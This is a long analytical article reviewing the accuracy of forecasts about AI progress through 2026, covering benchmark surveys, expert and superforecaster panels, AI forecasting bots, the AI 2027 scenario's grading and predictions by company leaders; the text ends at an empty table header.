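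The late group's forecasts may have been too high because they mixed two measurements. The 24% was the organizers' estimate from OpenAI's own results, adjusted for the cost of running o3. But Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome, and o3 never scored above 18.7% on those. Expecting a rise from 24% to about 50% is equivalent to expecting a rise from 18.7% to about 43%. Experts overreacted too. The analyst who wrote Epoch AI's review of the survey predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and attributes part of the mistake to reading too much into o3.

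People chose when to answer, and the keenest may have answered first, so this was not a true experiment. The organizers also took several weeks to update the starting scores, so some late respondents reasoned from old numbers. Still, forecasts on RE-Bench also rose after the announcement, although nobody had reported an o3 score on it, which suggests that respondents treated o3 as evidence about AI in general.

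### Calibration and timelines

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about a third did. The outcome fell inside 87% of the intervals for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Over all five benchmarks the share was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected with good calibration. These hundreds of intervals are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. If Cybench scores had risen more slowly, many of the intervals that missed would have contained the outcome.

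People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but they were not more accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, where higher is better and individual results ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmarks and the second 0.059. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Self-selection limits the comparison, since most of the later group still expected such machines by 2040. The result does suggest that when people expect human-level machines is a poor guide to how accurately they will forecast next year's scores.

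Several people who work on AI forecasting placed near the top of the leaderboard. Ajeya Cotra came third despite overestimating most of the benchmark scores, and two AI Futures Project staff members came 10th and 16th. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his own forecasts off the named leaderboard.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

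Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risk its models posed without safeguards. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity rising from low to medium, 65% for model autonomy rising from low to medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rising from medium to high. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

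Most of that comes from the weapons question, whose meaning changed when OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous, but they later resolved it as "yes". The Brier score for the other two questions is 0.14. If all three probabilities had been exactly right and the questions were independent, three rises would still have happened about 12% of the time, so the result is only a mild sign of error. The written reasons are more informative. Many respondents doubted that models could design truly new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI knows of no model that has. But they also did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Such help was enough for the high level, and GPT-5.2 seems to have provided it.

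The median respondent predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Another outdated starting value contributed to the error. The survey gave the current total as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so even starting from $6.4 billion the forecast would have been too low, at about $22 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the worst result in the survey.

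Public concern was the only question on which assuming no change would clearly have been more accurate than the forecasters' median. In late 2024, about 0.4% of Americans in Gallup's monthly poll named advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that this share would rise to 2%, but it rose to only about 0.6%. The forecasters had expected job losses and safety worries to draw more attention than they did.

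### The survey for 2026

The same organizers ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. According to AI Futures Project, it covered benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Two of its questions are about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which are broad measures that should last longer than a single test. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened markets with matching questions. The odds on those markets in March 2026 are forecasts made nearly ten months ahead.

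The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 at the start of the year. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year, so the "trend continues" forecast was about 169. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put the median near 172 and the chance of 175 or more at 33%.

The outcome will probably be above both figures. METR's study at Anthropic found that the whole industry had progressed about 1.4 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Applied to 15.5 points, that implies a gain of about 22 and a top score near 176. Cotra estimated that an index score of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath's three original tiers, and the best score on those tiers had reached 94% by September. If that relationship has held, this also implies an index score of about 176. Both estimates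 are rough, and the second would be too high if companies have trained their models especially hard on mathematics.

For the doubling-time question, whenever a model sets a record, the organizers fit a line to the logarithms of all the record time horizons from the preceding 12 months. A single lucky measurement therefore matters less than in a question about the highest value. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the median was about 3.9 months. One trader calculated that the seven record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 in February gave a doubling time of 3.7 months.

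METR has since reported one clear new record, a time horizon of more than 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The time horizon rose from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 16 hours in April 2026, which is 2.2 doublings in eight months, or again about 3.7 months per doubling. Because 16 hours is only a lower bound, the true doubling time may have been shorter. The market gave an 18% chance to a doubling time of less than three months, which traders estimated would require a time horizon of roughly 80 hours by the end of the year. METR's tasks cannot measure a time horizon that long, so it may be impossible to tell whether a model has reached it.

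The 2026 rules address several of the previous year's problems. A system counts only if running it costs no more than paying people to reach the same result, and it cannot take the best of several graded attempts where people would have no such advantage. If Epoch AI changes the meaning of its index, the organizers can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous. This may matter because the index has grown from 37 benchmarks to 41 since the survey. Uplift will be harder to settle by rule, given the gap between Anthropic employees' estimates and METR's measurements.

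## Expert panels, superforecasters and AI forecasters

Anyone could join the AI Digest's survey, so it is a poor test of whether subject knowledge or forecasting practice helps people more in forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruits both subject experts and *superforecasters* and compares the two groups. Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

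### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. It rewarded the 169 participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. Those forecasts were therefore made up to about three years ahead, and over that time a modest error in the rate of progress could grow large.

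The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
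| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but on each of the four questions the experts gave the actual result 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that rate would have missed on every question. The four ratios together are therefore worth little more than a single ratio of two to four as evidence that experts forecast AI better. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence.

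The experts' advantage disappeared over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made a much bigger difference, improving accuracy by about one standard deviation. Educated members of the public, who answered the same questions for comparison, scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

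Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat the baselines "no change" and "the trend continues". There is weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat "no change", but they did not beat "the trend continues". The baselines had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in the AI Digest's survey, respondents' views on human-level machines did not predict their accuracy.

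### Forecasts nearer one year ahead

The institute's newer project has shorter lead times. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, a series of monthly surveys called LEAP that began in June 2025. The panel started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

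Three of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 concern measures of ability that already have results.

| Measure | Time of survey | Typical expert forecast for the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Second half of 2025 | Below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% within weeks |
| 80% time horizon | June 2026 | 3.4 hours | About 3 hours by April 2026 |

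The figure for FrontierMath is an upper limit. Todd, who sits on the panel, forecast 32% and says he was more bullish than most. The best score passed 32% before the end of 2025, a year earlier than he forecast. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

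That result is less decisive than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader's comment below the institute's article points out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved one each. An exact 95% confidence interval for five successes out of 15 is 12% to 62%, so a model with a true success rate of 14% could, with a lot of luck, have solved five. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the best recorded score, whether or not luck contributed. Todd gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025. If that score is from the same set, it means eight problems solved, which luck is unlikely to explain.

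The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the 80% time horizon in December of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Panelists started from a value of 1.5 hours. But according to Todd, a model released in April had already reached three hours, at most half an hour below these medians. This was probably Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon METR did not report until May, so some panelists may have answered without knowing about it.

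The same problem is clearer in the institute's study of AI and biosecurity. Most of the specialists surveyed predicted that models would reach a certain threshold of expert-level knowledge around 2030, but tests showed that one model available at the time had already crossed it. No theory of progress would have corrected these forecasts, because the experts were wrong about what existing models could do. A specialist in biology may know exactly what a threshold means without knowing how close the latest model is to it.

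Forecasts in LEAP varied little with the forecaster's field. In the first three surveys, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs, question by question. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers to most questions, though where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Todd compared forecasts with later results and found that those of the public and the superforecasters were furthest below the outcomes, while those of AI experts were somewhat closer. This ranking is based on only a few questions, but it agrees with the results of the 2022 tournament.

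### Why skilled forecasters expected too little

Superforecasters usually start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened before, and move away from it only for good reasons. Metaculus runs forecasting bots with a prompt that gives the same advice, saying that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reprints the prompt and reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in that tournament resolved "no", compared with about 70% on Metaculus as a whole, which is why the advice usually works.

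For AI benchmarks, the status quo is that the best scores keep rising. Forecasters who use base rates must still choose which past events count as similar, and for a new technology that choice largely determines the forecast. A forecaster who asks how often a machine has won Olympiad gold finds no cases and gives a low probability, while one who asks how often the best score has risen over a year finds that it nearly always has.

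Even forecasters who used a trend could choose one that was too slow, as Todd did in early 2025. The panel's time-horizon forecast also implies a slow trend. A rise from 1.5 hours in June to 3.4 hours in December is 1.2 doublings, or one every five to six months. That is slower than METR's trends for the 50% time horizon since 2023 and since 2024, even though half of 2026 had already passed.

Percentage scores introduced another error. The best models had solved one of the 15 LiveCodeBench problems, or 7%, when the experts predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. That is nearly a straight line in percentage points, rising seven points in the first year and about five a year afterward. In log-odds, however, the gain is about 0.8 in the first year and less than 0.3 in each of the next four. Taken literally, the median forecast was for progress to slow to about a third of its initial rate. More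 likely, many panelists added a few points a year without noticing that this implied a slowdown.

All of these habits also affected the experts, so they better explain why forecasts were low than why the superforecasters' forecasts were the lowest. A stronger attachment to the status quo among superforecasters would explain the difference.

### In defense of the superforecasters

The same tendency to expect slow change helped superforecasters on climate technology, where they were far too optimistic but experts were even more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the tournament's median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and its median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

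Superforecasters expected less change than experts on every one of these questions for which the institute gives both figures. This made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' when a technology stalled, but less accurate when it advanced quickly. Four results in AI and two in climate technology are too few to show which happens more often.

LEAP's questions provide less evidence than their number suggests because their outcomes are correlated. Scores in mathematics and programming and time horizons on software tasks all rose with the same generations of models, and reasoning models improved all of them. If progress had slowed in late 2025, as some informed people expected, the panel would have looked cautious and sensible on every measure. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and according to Todd, AI seems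 to have solved one in September 2026. That early result also came from the same rapid improvement in ability.

Superforecasters have a good record in other areas. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, reports in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* that superforecasters predicted central banks' decisions more accurately than the prediction market Polymarket. The company has a commercial interest in that result, and Polymarket had no forecasts for some of the banks' meetings.

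These successes come from subjects in which the process being forecast changes slowly. A central bank, for example, has a fixed calendar and a few possible moves, and forecasters can study decades of its earlier decisions. Skill learned on such subjects should carry over better to AI questions about lawsuits, regulation or company finances than to questions about the next model's abilities.

### A million forecasts

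A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) gives a much broader view of how calibration varies by subject. Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts made over a decade on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to the Hebrew article *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (Blizovsky, 2026). In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar implies a probability of about 70%.

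On average, these probabilities were very close to the frequency of events. The preprint *The knowability of the future* also reports that calibration was already good at early stages, when information was scarce, and that this held across platforms and lead times from hours to years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the finding applies to large groups of forecasts and doesn't guarantee that any single forecast is reliable.

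The averages don't show the consistent errors in particular subjects. Forecasts were too low for elections and too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, which means that events in technology happened less often than the crowd expected.

This can be true even though nearly everyone expected too little progress on benchmarks, because the questions differ. The technology domain covers much more than AI, and a typical contract is about whether something will happen by a stated date, so a delay past that date makes the answer "no". Traders could easily overestimate the chance that a company will launch a product by June and still underestimate how well the product will perform. The study gives AI forecasters some reason to lower their probabilities for announced events with deadlines, but not their forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

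### AI systems as forecasters

AI may become better at forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that machines would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. LEAP's panelists have forecast this too. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's test by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

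Half the questions on that test, ForecastBench, come from prediction platforms, and a computer generates the other half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also scored slightly higher than the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms.

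The comparison is weaker than a direct test because the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The human forecasts all come from one round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions. The AI systems answered later ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It acknowledged that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The current data are not enough to establish which group forecasts better.

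A more basic objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the market's recent price with each question from a prediction platform. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A forecaster who repeats a good market's price will score well without knowing anything about the subject.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how several strategies score on the benchmark's index, after the usual adjustment for difficulty. The index converts a Brier score B into 100 × (1 − √B), so always answering 50% scores 50.

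| Forecaster | Index on questions from prediction platforms |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Repeating the market price therefore gives almost four-fifths of Cassi's advantage over a constant 50% forecast. The baseline models would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. However, Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market when tested separately (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Testing them separately is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

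The copying objection therefore applies to most of the leaderboard, but less to the top entries. It also applies to the superforecasters, who saw the market prices too and in some cases cited them in their reasoning. The problem is more serious for forecasts of AI capabilities a year ahead, because many relevant questions have no active market to copy.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids part of this problem in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots cannot see the forecasts of its professional forecasters. It takes ten professionals with strong records and the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines each team's forecasts, and compares the two on shared questions. For a question with a few possible answers, the score is

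100 × ln(b/p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, so the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

By spring 2026 the average score over 99 questions had risen to −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer average of −0.26. That score corresponds to a difference of about 0.3% in the probability given to the outcome, which is well within chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places in an individual ranking, but only six of the top ten, compared with nine in the spring. Using more bots did not by itself improve the result, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

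Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs finished second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Cup rankings depend heavily on how many questions an entrant answers, which favours bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring, in the top 3%, but was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

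de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, treats such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. He had nevertheless changed his mind about the machines. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people, and by August he thought they were close. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

All this progress has been in forecasts with short lead times. The spring tournament ran from January to April, and its questions resolved by May. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. Fast searching and steady attention to the news help a lot with such questions, but they help less when most of the relevant news is a year away.

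Forecasts about AI policy also tend to be conditional. An official may want to know how capable next year's models will be if companies delay training them, as Anthropic has announced it will. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test.

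### Forecasting scientific advances

The closest test of whether AI can predict research is CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned these events into questions for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each model on events that occurred after its training data ended.

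The models were good at recognizing methods. GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at picking which of four technical approaches to a problem later succeeded, compared with 25% for guessing. But when predicting whether a stated result would be achieved by a certain date, every model's accuracy was near 50%, below the 57% from always answering "no". A model can therefore give a convincing account of how an advance might happen even when it can't reliably predict whether it will.

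The models also dated advances too late, with a median error of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Part of this lateness arises because the test included only events that had happened by March 2026. A model whose training data end in August 2025 could therefore guess years too late but only a few months too early. A forecaster with sensible uncertainty about the future would also look slow on such a test.

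Timing was more predictable in AI than in the other sciences. The score for a date is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1. The models averaged 0.48 on advances in AI and between 0.20 and 0.29 in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. A constant error of about seven months would give 0.48. Although that accuracy is impressive for dating research results in general, it is poor for forecasts made only nine to twelve months ahead.

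Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background information on 100 events in AI. People were right 73% of the time about whether the advance would happen, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time. People were also better at identifying the method (67% against 40%) and at dating the event. However, they answered after the events, and some may have half-remembered the results, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison doesn't show what Cassi's system or the models of late 2026 could do.

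One question in the study had an outcome that nobody yet knew. In April 2026, the models had to predict when the best score on the current version of OSWorld, then 79.6%, would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. The rise from 79.6% to 83% is only 0.2 in log-odds. OSWorld scores had risen by about 2.1 in log-odds during 2025 and by another 0.4 in the first months of 2026, so extrapolating either rate in a straight line would have given a date between late May and the end of June.

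## Predictions by scenario writers, commentators and company leaders

In surveys and panels, everyone answers the same questions. People who publish forecasts on their own choose the questions, deadlines and wording, and they usually grade themselves too. That makes their records harder to compare, but most of the boldest public claims about next year's models come from them.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. It contains many numerical predictions, and two of its authors have checked those for 2025.

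In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, so the multiplier was about 0.19. Release dates also affect this result, since by November the best score had risen by more than two-thirds of the predicted gain.

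| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

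The time horizon has two grades because the AI Futures Project had published a faulty graph. Progress was much slower than the curve on the graph (0.66) but slightly faster than in a run of the project's model that matches the story (1.04). Readers in April 2025 saw only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast, while 1.04 is better evidence about the model.

Uplift scored only 17%. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because of a revised estimate of the level of uplift, not of its growth. When *AI 2027* appeared, METR had not yet released a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. According to the AI Futures Project, its estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Uplift had grown in the meantime, but lowering the starting estimate offset most of that growth.

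The overall grade depends on what one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction, got 58% to 66% depending on the details, and settled on roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them concern computing power, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If those seven had all been exactly on pace, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo give computing power less weight because they are mainly unsure how much ability a given amount of it will produce. That is a good reason in a forecast of capabilities, but the choice of average greatly changes the implied timeline. At 58% of the scenario's pace, twelve months of its events take almost 21 months, and at 84% they take about 14.

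The grade has since risen. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put it nearer 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. An outsider had reached a similar result in autumn 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* placed reality about one month behind the story six months after the story's publication, which implies a pace of a little over 80%.

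Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is weaker evidence. They concede that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. The story's riskier prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals failed. They estimate the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

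Kokotajlo also made predictions in a 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate, with a few exceptions. American restrictions on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both arrived in late 2022, well before he expected. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

### Todd's review of 18 months

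In October 2026 Todd reviewed his own forecasts as well as other people's. In March 2025 he had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation on each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far. He had also listed what would happen by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He now counts about three of those items as on track and three or four as too slow.

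Results have stayed within his stated intervals for three of the five formal forecasts he made for the LEAP panel. The other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low, although his 23% for the second was well above the panel's 14%. His forecast of six hours for the 80% time horizon, about twice the panel's median, looks better but may also turn out too low. A model had already reached half that in April, so six hours by December requires only one doubling in eight months, which is slower than even METR's long-run trend.

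Todd blames himself for hedging between two trends, misreading small percentages and giving too little weight to further acceleration. He also misjudged mathematics. He expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, so he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, but it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

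Todd ranks company leaders, who expected slightly too much progress, ahead of the AI experts, superforecasters and public, who all expected too little. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. The ranking is plausible, but it comes from a period when progress sped up, as does the success of the steeper trend lines. The comparison is also uneven, because the experts and superforecasters answered precise questions while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews.

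### What company leaders said

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as they predict. Two claims with clear dates provide a test of the rule.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the world was "three to six months" from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The three-to-six-month prediction can be checked, though he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. No outcome could prove the twelve-month prediction wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

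Amodei's prediction was wrong if he meant the whole software industry, but closer if he meant only Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found after six months that nothing of the kind had happened across the industry. A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code added to Anthropic's shared programs, and a much higher share if one also counts throwaway scripts. Shortly before that estimate, Amodei had told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then limited the claim to "many teams".

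By January 2026 some engineers had individually passed the mark. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, had written no code himself for more than two months, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). Across the company, AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) gives the 90% figure in its headline but the 80% figure for production code.

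So 14 months after the claim, Anthropic was still reporting a figure short of 90% by the most natural count. Redwood Research had expected the claim to take nine to 15 months in all to come true, and even that may have been slightly too short. Under Todd's rule, the claim had until September 2026. A year after the claim, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines everywhere, but gave no measurement. *2025 in AI predictions* marked the claim false and rejected the number of lines as a measure.

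The other claim came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In an October 2025 livestream, he said the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). The first target had a lead time of about ten months, but it was a goal, which is a weaker statement than a prediction.

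On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the intern milestone. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labor, and that agents were succeeding more often than in January at tasks of several lengths. However, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are far shorter than the multi-day tasks in the definition. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

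Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. A stricter judge could require an intern to work for days without help, in which case the goal would probably be met later. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. He has the relevant experience but is not independent of the company.

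Altman's claim therefore took about as long as he said, by OpenAI's own grading, and Amodei's took at least 2.3 times as long. Both are consistent with Todd's rule, but the rule is very loose. For a one-year claim, it allows anything from one to three years, so a leader could be wrong by two years without contradicting it. The most ambitious claims also can't yet prove the rule wrong. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and tripling his lead time moves the deadline to 2029.

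A few predictions by people who were not leading AI companies were more accurate. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 50% time horizon passed eight hours in February, though its 80% time horizon was still well short of that in April. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw the advances in mathematics.

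### Ajeya Cotra's two years

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are unusually easy to check because she states medians, percentiles and deadlines. She later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her answers to the AI Digest's survey for 2025 had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She also underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion, partly because the survey's starting value was outdated. People usually complain of the opposite, that forecasters underrate benchmarks and overrate practical use.

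Cotra overestimated AI abilities for 2025 but underestimated them for 2026. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her forecasts for software "much too conservative" because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By April, with more than eight months left in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had passed her 20th percentile. METR's tasks are too short to show whether a model has reached her median. Lowering every forecast for 2026 to correct for her 2025 overestimates would have made the errors larger.

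She also made ten forecasts about concrete tasks, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports their status as of 13 August.

| Field | About 80% likely in 2026 | Status | About 20% likely in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
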